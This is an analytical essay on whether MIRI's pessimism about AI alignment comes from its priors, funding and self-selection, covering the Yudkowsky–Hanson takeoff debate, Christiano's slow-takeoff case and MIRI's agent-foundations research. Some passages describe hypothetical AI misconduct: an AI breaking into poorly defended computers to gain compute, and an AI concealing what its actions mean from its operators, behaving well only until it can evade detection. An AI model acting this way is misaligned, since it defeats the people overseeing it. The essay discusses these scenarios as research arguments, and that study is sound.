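# How MIRI's assumptions and incentives bear on its pessimism about AI alignment

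## What MIRI is and how a source's background bears on its verdict

In January 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, stated that the field of AI alignment was "very unlikely" to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers intend, even when it is more capable than they are. MIRI expects extinction to follow once people lose control of such a system. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, wrote the statement in a strategy update that moved its main effort from research to policy and public communication. In MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) the staff described themselves as "increasingly pessimistic" that humanity would solve the problem in time. MIRI's website still describes alignment as "not on track to be solved" before the leading companies build AI smarter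 than humans.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and writer, founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, under the name Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. They aimed to speed up the creation of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years Yudkowsky had decided that great intelligence would not make an AI benevolent, and the organisation turned to alignment. He still has a strong influence on MIRI's strategy, and it made him chair of the board to reflect this when it announced new leadership in 2023. Nate Soares, a former Google engineer, joined in 2014 and, according to MIRI's *Our Team*, is the main author of most of its mathematical research agenda. He was executive director until 2023 and is now president. Bourgon joined in 2012, soon after finishing a master's degree in engineering, and ran operations for years before he took over from Soares. In 2023 the board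 gave Yudkowsky, Soares and Bourgon separate budgets for technical research because they disagreed about which directions were promising.

MIRI fears superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds the best humans at essentially all mental tasks. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) defines it slightly more broadly, to include economic and military capacities as well as scientific ones. A verdict on pace is a public judgement on whether alignment research will succeed before someone builds superintelligence. It compares the work that remains with the time that remains. In an autumn 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers, the median expected wait for artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human breadth of ability) was nine years and the mean was 14.6, with one person expecting 52. There is no comparable figure for the remaining work. Bourgon's statement rests on the opinion that current understanding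 falls far short of what the task requires, and that most of the field works on topics peripheral to the core difficulties. To agree with him, a reader must already have a view of what the core difficulties are.

A verdict on pace is also narrower than a forecast of extinction. Soares recently told a podcast that he thinks humanity more likely than not has less than a decade left (Gioino, 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*). That estimate includes the chance that governments stop the companies first. Someone could accept everything MIRI believes about alignment research and still put the odds of extinction far lower because they expect governments to act.

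### Priors, motives and selection

A researcher's prior, meaning what they believed before seeing the evidence, shapes how they read it, so two honest researchers can disagree about whether the same experiment counts as progress. One reader who replied to Bourgon's statement raised roughly this concern about MIRI, worrying that it was "over-anchoring" on its own ontology, its basic picture of what kind of thing it is trying to align. The commenter guessed that only ten to twenty people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, many of them with similar backgrounds, and compared them to the late nineteenth-century physicists who spent decades looking for the ether because they took absolute rest for granted. A hard problem can look impossible to people with the wrong concepts. The comparison is a fair warning about MIRI's confidence but a weaker reason for hope, since the physicists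 had no deadline and their history doesn't show that the right concepts for alignment will be found within ten years.

Motivated pessimism is a gloomy belief that someone holds partly because it serves their income, standing or self-image. MIRI depends on donors, and in a fundraising appeal MIRI (2025) described its main work up to about 2022 as technical research and its work since then as raising an alarm. An organisation that raises alarms has an obvious interest in there being a danger to warn about. *Living with Ignorance*, a philosophical essay on how laypeople should treat experts, considers cases where an expert's economic, professional or personal interests do not quite match the layperson's. Its position is that such a mismatch is a possibility one must take seriously and some reason for scepticism, but does not establish that the expert is deceiving anyone.

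Deceit would be the wrong thing to look for at MIRI, because people sincerely believe things that flatter them or keep them employed, and they act on those beliefs even when that means giving something up. Gioino reported that Soares has paid nothing into his retirement account for about ten years, which is decent evidence that he means what he says, but not that he is right.

Selection can distort a group's verdict even if everyone in it reasons well and nobody profits. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a ten-step argument in which a fifth of the remaining newcomers lose faith at each step and leave. About one in ten reach the end, and all of them agree with the conclusion, whether or not it is true. They feel secure and come to see objectors as ridiculous or as trolls, partly because the people who left at step two never worked out a proper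 reply to step seven. Bourgon described MIRI as a group of people who share "a loose set of intuitions" about the dangers of smarter-than-human AI. Shared intuitions are a perfectly good basis for a research group, but they mean that agreement among MIRI's staff adds little to the word of any one of them, and that their disagreements may be more informative.

### Why an origin refutes nothing

Even if MIRI's leaders became pessimists because they benefited from it, it would not follow that alignment research is going well. Inferring that a belief is false because its origin is disreputable is the genetic fallacy, and Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, explains where this inference goes wrong. Whether the cat is on the mat does not depend on who believes it or why. One of his examples is close to the charge against MIRI. A politician adopts a position on gun control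 only because a study shows that her constituents would not elect her otherwise. Her motive does not make the position wrong. Klement adds that the position would not be right just because it had cost her campaign contributions, and the same goes for Soares and his retirement account.

Klement's more useful point is that learning a belief came from an unreliable source removes a reason to hold it but gives no reason to hold its opposite. A magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions, is right half the time, so its answer is no evidence either way. Only an *anti-reliable* source, one that produces false beliefs more often than true ones, would give us a reason to believe the opposite, and Klement thinks such sources are rare. Wishful thinking is not anti-reliable, and presumably neither is its pessimistic counterpart. So a successful attack on MIRI's motives would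 return readers to whatever they thought about alignment before they heard MIRI's view, but it would not give them a reason for optimism.

A stronger claim is available when the reader can inspect the argument itself. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, put it in terms of probability, with a garden sprinkler. The sprinkler runs during 10% of the night, and while it runs the sidewalk is slippery with 90% probability. Knowing only that it is night, you should put the chance of a slippery sidewalk at 9%. Knowing that the sprinkler is on, you should say 90%, and the further news that it is night changes nothing, because night affects the sidewalk only by way of the sprinkler. Statisticians say that the sprinkler "screens off" the night. Yudkowsky arranged truth, argument and expert opinion in the same kind of chain: true claims tend to have good arguments behind them, and good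 arguments tend to convince experts. Once you know the argument fully, the expert's opinion has nothing left to add:

P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

An expert's motives matter only when you rely on the expert's opinion. If MIRI has a sound argument that alignment is far behind, and you can check every step, it does not matter who pays Soares.

This rule is convenient for the founder of MIRI, so a reader could reasonably want to hear it from someone else. Klement, writing about logic rather than AI, reaches nearly the same conclusion. Yudkowsky also stated the rule's limits, against his own interest. In *The Genetic Fallacy* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he granted that clear enough evidence makes a belief's origin irrelevant. For example, it no longer matters that the chemist Kekulé first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream. But he held that without such evidence people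 *should* look at where a claim came from, and should distrust those with untrustworthy motives who can offer nothing beyond their own authority. He credits Hal Finney with the term "genetic heuristic" for this proper use of a claim's origins.

In the same essay, Yudkowsky also advised extreme suspicion towards anyone who rejects a source but finds that its early suggestions all still seem right. MIRI gave up its founding belief, that greater intelligence brings greater morality, within about three years. By its founder's standard, it should also have re-examined its other ideas from those years.

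### What testimony is worth

Few readers can check every step of MIRI's case. Yudkowsky's rule assumes a listener who knows enough to follow the technical argument. He conceded in *Argument Screens Off Authority* that some reliance on authority always remains, because a good authority is more likely to know of counterevidence and because some steps rest on intuitions that take decades to acquire. A verdict on pace involves many such steps, so most people who accept it are deferring, which means they move their own estimate towards someone else's because of who that person is. In 2022, the essay *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* opened a separate dispute about how much deference Yudkowsky has earned.

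For people in this position, facts about the speaker are legitimate evidence. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagined sitting in a parked car with closed eyes while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. You have some reason to believe the descriptions until you open your eyes and see that the speaker is blindfolded. The descriptions may still all be correct, but you no longer have that reason to believe them. Goldman compared a layperson facing rival experts to a juror facing rival eyewitnesses. The juror did not see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is.

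An example with invented figures shows how much this can matter, though nobody has measured the corresponding rates for MIRI. If you start out thinking there is a 50% chance that alignment is far behind, you can picture 200 equally likely situations, 100 in which it is far behind and 100 in which it is not. A careful source says "far behind" in 95 of the first hundred and 10 of the second. The claim is true in 95 of the 105 situations in which you would hear it, so hearing it should raise your estimate to about 90%. A source inclined to gloom also says "far behind" in 95 of the first hundred, but says it in 60 of the second. The claim is then true in 95 of 155 situations, so hearing it should raise your estimate only to about 61%.

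Both sources detect bad situations equally well. They differ only in how often they raise a false alarm, and a pessimistic prior, a paying audience or a self-selected staff can each increase that rate. Even if the false-alarm rate were 95%, a warning would leave your estimate at 50%, which illustrates Klement's point about the eight-ball. With the original figures, a second gloomy source with the same habits but independent judgement would raise your estimate from 61% to about 71%, whereas someone who joined the group because she already agreed would add very little. If the gloomy source instead reported that alignment was *not* far behind, the same figures imply that your estimate should fall from 50% to about 11%.

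### Three tests

Nobody can observe how often MIRI would say alignment was "far behind" if it were going well, but three tests of MIRI's history since 2000 provide indirect evidence.

If MIRI's leaders were pessimists before pessimism brought them money or attention, then money and attention did not make them pessimists. Those incentives could still help explain why their pessimism lasted, because a salary can keep a person from reconsidering an opinion they already held.

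Checking whether a source's belief changed when the evidence did is mainly a test of its priors. We would expect a careful source to become more pessimistic after a research failure. If it also becomes more pessimistic after successes, that suggests a high rate of false alarms, unless it can explain why those successes didn't bear on the problem. Ideally, it would have said beforehand what real success would look like.

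Agreement from someone who would profit from the contrary view is stronger evidence for a verdict than agreement from a colleague. Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement* gives Soares's figure of more than 50% for extinction within a decade, alongside figures of about 10% from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, and more than 10% from Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic is a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable AI models, and it would plainly do better if alignment is manageable. Hubinger's figure is therefore good support for taking the danger seriously, but it lends rather little support to MIRI's degree of confidence.

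These numbers are unreliable, though. MIRI quotes Hinton giving 10% over twenty years as the figure he would offer to governments, and also saying in April 2024 that he thinks the risk is above 50%. The numbers are also forecasts of extinction, so we can only guess at a verdict on pace from them. And opposite incentives do not guarantee independent judgement, since an employee of a frontier lab may have learned to worry about alignment by reading Yudkowsky.

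## 2000 to 2012: MIRI comes to expect a fast takeoff

MIRI's founders wanted to build superintelligence quickly because they expected it to be good. Yudkowsky had held this view since at least 1997. He later reconstructed his reasoning, with some embarrassment, in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008).

The argument was roughly that if life has no meaning, all outcomes are worth the same, so you can leave that possibility out of your plans and should act as if life has a meaning, even though you don't know what it is. Philosophers had failed to find it in 2,500 years, so the problem was probably too hard for humans, and we needed a superintelligence to solve it. When people objected that a superintelligence might wipe out humanity, the young Yudkowsky answered that either doing so was right or nothing was right, in which case nobody had grounds for objecting.

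By 2008 MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, thought his mistake had been to assume that any mind that worked out what was right would feel bound to do it. An AI could understand human morality perfectly well and have no inclination to follow it. He also thought he could have found the mistake much sooner, because he was good at refuting other people but never turned that skill on a conclusion he liked. So he has admitted to serious motivated reasoning, though it made him too optimistic.

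MIRI dates its turn to alignment to about 2003, but Yudkowsky's thinking had begun to change before that. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001) already treated an AI's benevolence as something its designers would have to build in, and described an architecture for it. The 2001 paper is better evidence than his recollections in 2008, when he warned that he didn't trust his memory of his old ideas. He therefore started to abandon the founding premise within about a year of the founding, when doing so undercut MIRI's reason for existing, and it is hard to see what he stood to gain. But he was not yet a pessimist, since he presumably thought that people could build the benevolent AI whose design he had published.

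Yudkowsky kept one idea from his optimistic years, which the mathematician I. J. Good had suggested in 1965: a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". In 1997 Yudkowsky saw this as a reason to hurry, partly because he feared that nanotechnological weapons would arrive before superintelligence did. Once he stopped expecting a superintelligence to be moral by nature, the prospect of an explosion alarmed him. He believed in an explosion before he became a pessimist, so he can't have adopted the belief to frighten donors. But he formed it at a time when, by his own account, he reasoned badly, and when he made other forecasts about technology that failed.

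### How one AI could outrun the world

A fast takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence in hours to months, often inside one project. Yudkowsky called it "foom". He defended the idea most fully in 2008, in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson that ran to dozens of posts on the blog they shared, including Yudkowsky's *Whence Your Abstractions?* (2008). *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes him explaining that by "fast" he meant "a timescale of weeks or hours rather than years or decades".

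He starts by distinguishing the things that get improved from the process that improves them. Natural selection produced cats, but cats did not go on to improve natural selection. A few of its products, such as sexual reproduction, did improve it, and each time life on Earth began to change faster. Similarly, scientific discoveries lead to further discoveries, but scientists make them with much the same brain as the first farmers had. An AI that understood its own code could rewrite the part of itself that does the designing, then use the improved part to rewrite itself again.

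Yudkowsky illustrated this with a bond. If you buy a bond and never reinvest the interest, your returns grow linearly, y = mt, where m is the rate and t is time. If you use the interest to buy more bonds, your rate of gain depends on how much you already have, so dy/dt = my, and your holdings grow exponentially, in proportion to e^(mt). Humans already make roughly exponential progress with brains that stay the same. If the researchers were improving too, Yudkowsky thought, progress should be faster than exponential.

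You need a value for m to calculate a speed from this model. At 3% a year the holdings double about every 23 years, and at 3% a day they double about every 23 days. Yudkowsky didn't claim to know the value for an AI. He expected so many jumps and bottlenecks that nobody could calculate the trajectory, and said he would stick to qualitative predictions.

Yudkowsky did have reasons to think the process would be fast if it happened at all. He compared a self-improving AI to a pile of uranium, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that may split others. Let k be the average number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. If k is 0.9, one improvement leads to about nine more in total and the process dies out. If k stays even slightly above 1, the improvements keep multiplying until the AI reaches a physical limit. By his figures, neutron output in a plutonium accident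 can double in a tenth of a second when k is only 1.0006.

He also argued that it would be a strange coincidence for a takeoff to happen on a human timescale. A processor running at two billion cycles a second performs about 10^15 steps in a week and about 10^19 in a century. He considered this a narrow range and saw no reason for an AI's growth to fall within it. He therefore expected a takeoff to last less than a week or more than a century, and he thought that if it took more than a century, some faster AI would take off first. He admitted that this was a naive version of the argument. Its obvious weakness is that humans build the AI, supply its hardware and run many of the experiments it needs, so its pace would depend on theirs for a while.

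Extra hardware could suddenly speed up an AI's self-improvement. Yudkowsky imagined an AI running on a thousand processors that expects to need fifty years to make the improvements it has in mind. It breaks into badly defended computers across the internet, or earns enough money to rent more, and ends up with ten thousand times the computing power. Even if this makes it only ten times faster, it could finish the improvements in five years.

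Yudkowsky thought a small organisation could achieve this, because a well-designed mind would need so little data that a small group of programmers, and later the internet, could teach it enough. He also expected the first project to reach the threshold to keep its lead, because improvements would be hard to share. The AI programs of 2008 had such different designs that nobody could transfer what one had learned to another, and he thought an AI that improved its own code would have the same trouble selling the improvement. *Foom & Doom 1*, a later essay on these scenarios, calls this picture a "brain in a box in a basement".

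Yudkowsky wrote that his argument would still hold if takeoff took two years rather than a week. Hanson pointed out that if people could see the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years might be difficult but was hardly unheard of. His case therefore depends at least as much on one project's lead as on the speed of takeoff.

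His main evidence came from evolution. Humans and chimpanzees have similar brain anatomy and share most of their DNA, but only humans built a technological civilisation. He took this as a "light suggestion" that a few final changes to a mind can enormously increase what it can do. He also inferred that evolution had not run into strongly diminishing returns on its way to human intelligence, and he thought the obvious flaws in human reasoning meant that minds could be much smarter than ours.

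To his credit, he said what would count against his view. He thought it possible but unlikely that researchers would smoothly improve an AI to average human ability while it had little insight into its own workings. If they did, he said, it would count against him "to some degree". If they then smoothly improved it past the level of a very smart human without an intelligence explosion, he said his analysis would have failed.

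### Hanson's case for shared progress

Hanson also expected dramatic growth. He thought the next great innovation might make the world economy double every month or so, but he expected the whole economy to take part. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares his view to the agricultural and industrial revolutions, in which each invention gave people a starting point for the next, from gears to the steam engine to the railway. Yudkowsky, who warned that he might be getting Hanson wrong, described Hanson's view as a large population of specialised AIs that trade knowledge and skills, with no single AI surpassing everyone else.

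Luke Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, ranked Hanson among the most informed critics of a "local" intelligence explosion, in which one small team starts with resources that are tiny by world standards and finds one big innovation in software. This is generous praise from someone who ran MIRI from 2011 to 2015.

Hanson thought that the local version required an absurd amount of growth. The world has roughly ten billion people, so an AI able to take it over would need about ten billion times the capacity of one person, and it would presumably start with less than one person's. He estimated that its capacity would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude, or over sixty doublings, in about a week. Yudkowsky replied that he had not meant this. He expected that reaching the critical point would take some years of work, that the AI would then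 improve between a hundredfold and a millionfold before it could build molecular machinery, and that it would keep growing after that.

Hanson also distrusted the mathematics. In a real economy, dozens of factors speed each other up, yet the total usually grows at a steady exponential rate because other effects hold it back. If you choose two factors that reinforce each other and ignore everything else, you can always build a model that predicts explosive growth. The point about human flaws didn't impress him either, because he said he could tell that a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

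This dispute rested on a disagreement about what makes a mind powerful. Yudkowsky thought it was mostly architecture, and that architecture came from deep insights that a small group might have. Hanson thought that most of what humans have inherited is accumulated content, meaning a vast number of modest innovations in bodies, minds, habits and industries. If he was right, a small team with a brilliant design would still lack nearly everything that makes the rest of the world productive. It would have to buy this from other people or spend a long time learning it, and either way the rest of the world would keep up. He has since added that an AI with human-level ability at most jobs would need a range of skills closer to a nation's than to a firm's.

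They also disagreed about how to argue the question. Hanson relied on concepts that economists had tested on many cases over decades, and he thought a new theory should work on familiar cases before anyone applied it to the distant future. Yudkowsky answered that by grouping AI with farming and industry, Hanson had already assumed that AI resembled them in the ways that mattered. He asked how anyone could have predicted the rise of humans using only concepts tested before humans existed. Hanson conceded that some observers in that position might not have had enough evidence to make a decent prediction.

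Nobody could settle this in 2008, because no AI came near the abilities they were arguing about. Hanson and Yudkowsky each had to decide which past events AI would resemble, and their conclusions depended mostly on that choice. Hanson's complaint that Yudkowsky was relying on an untested theory seems fair, and Yudkowsky was remarkably confident given how little evidence he had. His expectation of a fast takeoff was a prior that he brought to everything he later learned about AI.

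### Christiano's slow takeoff

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, made a case for expecting gradual progress in a 2018 essay called *Takeoff speeds*. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world economic output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output growing at 3% a year takes more than twenty years to double, so Christiano's slow takeoff would still be faster than any growth in history, and very easy to notice.

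His main argument was that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at improving AI, someone will build one that is mediocre at it. People will put the mediocre one to work because it is useful and they have competitors. By the time the excellent one arrives, progress will already have sped up, and other developers will have systems nearly as good. A lone project could leap ahead only if everyone else had overlooked something very valuable, which becomes less likely as more money and talent enter the field.

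He also answered the comparison with chimpanzees. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so that ability could stay low for a long time and then rise quickly once it began to matter for survival. AI developers look for useful abilities from the start, so they should find the intermediate stages that evolution skipped.

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about the essay at length in 2021. Yudkowsky granted that a weaker AI would come before each stronger one, but thought the gap might be as short as two hours. He also doubted that a visible warning would produce a sensible response. He thought the Covid pandemic had alarmed governments but hadn't led them to do what people who had thought hard about pandemics would have done, and he expected the same with AI. They had trouble finding near-term events on which their forecasts differed enough for a good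 bet. It is therefore hard to judge between them, since many years of ordinary AI progress could fit both views.

### What a fast takeoff does to the odds

If takeoff is fast, developers go from AI that is too weak to do much harm to AI that can kill everyone, with hardly any time to study the systems in between. Their alignment method then has to work on the first critical attempt, meaning the first time they rely on it to control a system powerful enough to make failure permanent. In 2008 Yudkowsky described this as the kind of problem "where the price of one mistake can be instant death".

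Suppose, purely for illustration, that a method has a 30% chance of working on any given attempt. With one attempt, the chance of success is 30%. If a slow takeoff allows five attempts, and people can recover from each failure, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

or about 83%, provided that the attempts are independent. The method is no better in the second case than in the first. Two people could therefore agree about the quality of every alignment paper ever written and still reach opposite verdicts on pace, because one expects a single attempt and the other expects several.

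The assumption also raises the standard a method has to meet. Yudkowsky wanted an AI whose values would stay fixed through a billion successive changes to its own code. If each change had a one-in-a-billion chance of corrupting those values, they would have only about a 37% chance of surviving all the changes. No practical amount of testing could show that the risk per change was so low. So he wanted something close to mathematical proof, and he saw the ordinary engineering approach of building a system and fixing whatever goes wrong as hopeless.

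MIRI's reply to the five-attempt calculation is that the attempts are not independent, because success on weak systems may not carry over to strong ones. Yudkowsky gave an example in his exchange with Christiano. Before there is an AI that can completely hide what its actions mean from its operators, there will be one that can hide only 95% of it. The weaker AI behaves well to avoid getting caught, and its operators conclude that their method works. The stronger AI that follows can hide everything, so it no longer has this reason to behave well, and the earlier success is little evidence that the method will work on it.

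How much this changes the odds depends on how closely the attempts' outcomes are linked. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the whole approach is hopeless for strong systems, and that otherwise each attempt has a 60% chance of working. A single attempt still has a 30% chance of working, but five attempts raise the chance of at least one success to only about 49%. If there is instead a 30% chance that the approach works every time and a 70% chance that it never works, further attempts don't improve the odds.

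So MIRI is right that 83% is far too generous, but 30% is right only if people learn nothing useful from failure, and they often learn something. An engineer who watches one method fail can choose another, which may make later attempts better than the first. The reply also changes what MIRI has to prove. If weak systems are a poor guide to strong ones, the first critical attempt is dangerous even in a slow takeoff, and speed matters less than it seemed to in 2008. In 2025, critics were still arguing about whether MIRI's case depended on takeoff speed.

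### Two early critics

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had served as MIRI's director of research, published *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* in October 2010. The scary idea was that anyone who built advanced AI without a provably safe design would very probably cause human extinction. Goertzel complained that he couldn't find a careful argument for this in MIRI's writings, so he pieced one together. Its premises were that a mind picked at random would probably not care about humans; that human values are fragile, so a rough copy of them might not be good enough; and that a hard takeoff is fairly likely once AI reaches a certain level, and people would have little hope of stopping it.

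He answered that people would design an AI and then teach it, not pick a mind at random. He accepted that a hard takeoff could happen, but only after an AI had plainly shown the general intelligence of a very capable human, and he expected progress to that level to be fairly gradual. In the meantime, researchers could experiment on early systems and build a theory of AI safety from what they learned. He was in effect assuming that they would get several attempts and could recover from the ones that failed.

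Yudkowsky had already dealt with part of this in the Hanson debate. He too had talked about AIs with random goals, but he had also described researchers who tried to make an AI value happiness by training it on pictures of smiling people. He expected such an AI to fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. His point was that people can aim for a good outcome and still get a bad one. Goertzel was largely right about the lack of a proper written argument. MIRI was already twelve years old in 2012, when Muehlhauser and his colleague Anna Salamon set out the case in an academic paper, *Intelligence Explosion*. Muehlhauser also published a long dialogue with Goertzel that year.

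In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* why he would not recommend MIRI to donors. He agreed with Yudkowsky that a single untested attempt would be extremely dangerous, and he argued that MIRI's own plan carried this danger. If a team built an all-powerful AI around a theory of friendliness that it could not test in practice, he expected some error in the theory to ruin everything, however brilliant the team was.

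Karnofsky preferred what he called tool AI, which would work like a mapping program that finds the best route and displays it but doesn't drive the car. He thought MIRI had neglected this option, and that its picture of the future depended on many more separate assumptions than it appeared to. Yudkowsky replied that a tool powerful enough to matter would produce plans too complicated for people to check, so its designers would have to solve much of the same problem to trust it.

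Karnofsky was harsher about the organisation. He thought MIRI had few impressive achievements or endorsements from outside experts, that its staff believed themselves unusually rational with little evidence for it, and that they avoided projects that would have tested their abilities. He concluded that, given the money MIRI already had, withholding donations would probably serve its mission better than giving. Muehlhauser conceded many of these points in his reply and listed improvements in how MIRI managed itself.

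Karnofsky criticised MIRI's competence but did not accuse anyone of inventing a danger to raise money. He later changed his mind about the danger itself, and by 2016 he considered advanced AI one of the most important risks to work on. But his complaint about feedback still bears on MIRI's verdict. MIRI spent its first twelve years working mainly on questions where evidence could not easily prove it wrong, and people can keep their initial beliefs for a very long time under those conditions.

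## 2013 to 2017: Agent foundations and what MIRI counts as progress

In 2013 MIRI took its present name and made mathematical research its main work. Karnofsky had complained a year earlier that it had few achievements that outside experts could recognise, and outsiders can at least check theorems. MIRI came to call this research agent foundations, the study of how an idealised agent should hold beliefs, make decisions and trust its own reasoning. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) laid out the programme. According to a later note in MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), the paper got this title only in 2016, when MIRI needed to distinguish it from a second agenda, on machine learning.

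Soares and Fallenstein wanted to know how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals its makers give it, how to specify good goals, and how to make sure the agent lets people correct their mistakes. Most of the problems they could start on immediately concerned reliability. To show why reliability needs theory, they described an evolutionary algorithm that two researchers had used to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The resulting circuit used the tracks on its circuit board as a makeshift radio to pick up signals from nearby computers. The algorithm would never have found this design in a simulation that included only the features the researchers thought relevant.

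A superintelligence would presumably find much stranger solutions. Soares and Fallenstein concluded that extensive testing and a gut feeling that the system would keep behaving well were not enough. The system's makers also needed to understand precisely what problem it was supposed to solve, and why this particular system would solve it. Nobody could explain why a system would work before it existed, but mathematicians could start describing the problem.

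MIRI wanted to do for reasoning in general what Claude Shannon had done for chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because neither player's next move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Shannon described an ideal solution, which was to follow every possible sequence of moves to the end of the game and work backwards. No computer can search every sequence, but it would be hard to explain why any practical shortcut should work without having the ideal solution in mind.

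### Uncertainty about logic

Suppose you drop a ball into a box containing a very complicated machine with two exits. Even with the complete blueprint, you may not know where the ball will come out, because you can't work through the blueprint quickly enough. This is called logical uncertainty. Any AI that thinks about the consequences of a plan will face it, yet standard probability theory assumes that anyone with the blueprint already knows the exit.

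Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, illustrated the difficulty with the digits of π. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit is a 7. The laws of probability require that

if A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B)

If φ is true, it is a mathematical truth, so every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. You would therefore have to be at least as sure of φ as you are that 1 + 1 = 2. If φ is false, you would have to give it a probability of zero, by similar reasoning. But a sensible person who hasn't calculated the digit would give φ a probability of about 10%.

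Their solution treated a reasoner's beliefs as prices on a stock market. Each mathematical claim has a share that pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 10 cents means a belief of 10%. If the reasoner priced "this digit is a 7" at 50 cents for one late digit after another, a trader could sell a share each time for 50 cents and have to pay out $1 on about one share in ten. The trader would make an average profit of 40 cents a share indefinitely.

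A reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no reasonably efficient trading program that risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits from it in this way. Its price for the digits therefore has to settle near 10 cents, unless some efficient program can predict them better.

Garrabrant and colleagues found an algorithm that meets this condition and proved that a surprising number of good properties follow from it. A logical inductor learns patterns among mathematical facts, often long before it can prove those facts. Given unlimited time, its beliefs become consistent. It also learns what its own beliefs are and comes to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones.

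I. J. Good, who proposed the intelligence explosion, had noticed the underlying problem by 1950, so this was progress on an old question. But it was far from a usable design. The algorithm wastes enormous amounts of computing power and makes no decisions, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with only loose bounds on how long that takes. Garrabrant and colleagues themselves called it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

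### Trusting a successor

MIRI's work on reflective reasoning concerned an AI that has to judge a smarter version of itself. For example, an operating system might be free to replace its own code but required never to overwrite a certain file. Before installing a new version, the system looks for a proof that the new version will leave the file alone. It can't work out everything the new version will do, because then the new version wouldn't be any smarter. Instead, it has to reason more abstractly that the new version acts only when it can prove an action is safe, and that anything the new version can prove is true.

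The trouble is the assumption that whatever it can prove is true. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Martin Löb later proved a related theorem. If □P means that the system has a proof of P, then

if the system proves □P → P, it also proves P

A system that could prove its own proofs trustworthy in every case could prove anything, including that 0 = 1. A system can safely approve a successor that relies on weaker assumptions than its own, but that successor can only approve one with still weaker assumptions, so the chain of successors eventually ends. Soares and Fallenstein called this the Löbian obstacle.

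People hire colleagues cleverer than themselves without first resolving the paradox that Löb's theorem raises about self-trust, and Soares acknowledged that humans more or less manage to trust themselves. He wanted to formalize that intuition. Logical induction partly did so, since a logical inductor can trust its later beliefs without running into the paradox.

### A theory as the measure of success

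If running a superintelligence safely requires a theory of why its reasoning stays reliable, experiments on today's AI barely count as progress. An experiment on a trained neural network, a program that learns by adjusting huge numbers of internal values, shows how the network behaved in the situations the experimenters tried, but Soares and Fallenstein were worried about situations nobody had thought of.

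MIRI's idea of progress is clearest in a 2016 email by Yudkowsky, which Soares (2016) reproduced in an appendix to *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*. Yudkowsky used the example of an off switch to describe the stages of progress. At first, people joke that it might be dangerous to be the person holding the switch. Then they realise that nobody knows how to give an AI goals that leave it indifferent to whether someone changes them. Next they solve the problem for an imaginary computer with unlimited power, and much later they find a version that works with real machine learning. An early proposal by Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, failed completely, but Yudkowsky counted it as a lot of progress because it made the problem clear.

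This at least gave MIRI a scale it had written down in advance, and logical induction was a success on it, but the scale was very hard for anyone else to use. Yudkowsky expected the ideas that eventually mattered to be so simple that a reviewer would think "Oh I could have thought of that." He thought difficult proofs usually meant that researchers were still confused. He may well have been right about how good theory develops, but an outsider can't tell whether an easy result is deep or trivial, and can't treat difficulty as a sign of progress either.

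A research adviser to one of MIRI's funders gave double Q-learning as a contrasting example of progress, and said that good research on reasoning flaws should look like this. Q-learning, a popular way to train AI by reward, tends to overestimate how good a situation is. Researchers developed double Q-learning to correct this, and it improved the performance of modern systems. This is clearly progress if you expect to make AI safe by finding and fixing faults, but it doesn't bring anyone much closer to a theory of reliable reasoning.

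Soares called this kind of work a good place to focus and thought the machine-learning field would do it without MIRI's help. But he said he was probably "much more pessimistic" than the adviser about making AI safe at large scale without a principled understanding of how it reasons.

Any judgment about the pace of progress depends on the standard used, because the standard determines how much work remains. Thousands of machine-learning researchers might be shortening the list of unsolved problems by the adviser's standard, but by MIRI's, a handful of mathematicians were working on the problem while everyone else was mostly using up the time left to solve it.

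### Did deep learning make the standard obsolete?

One objection is that MIRI chose its standard before anyone knew what successful AI would look like. Yudkowsky had wanted something close to mathematical proof since at least 2008, when a programmer could more easily imagine writing an AI's reasoning by hand. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, produces systems whose reasoning nobody designed. The objection doesn't quite fit the agenda itself, because deep learning was already winning image-recognition contests by 2012, slightly before the agenda appeared.

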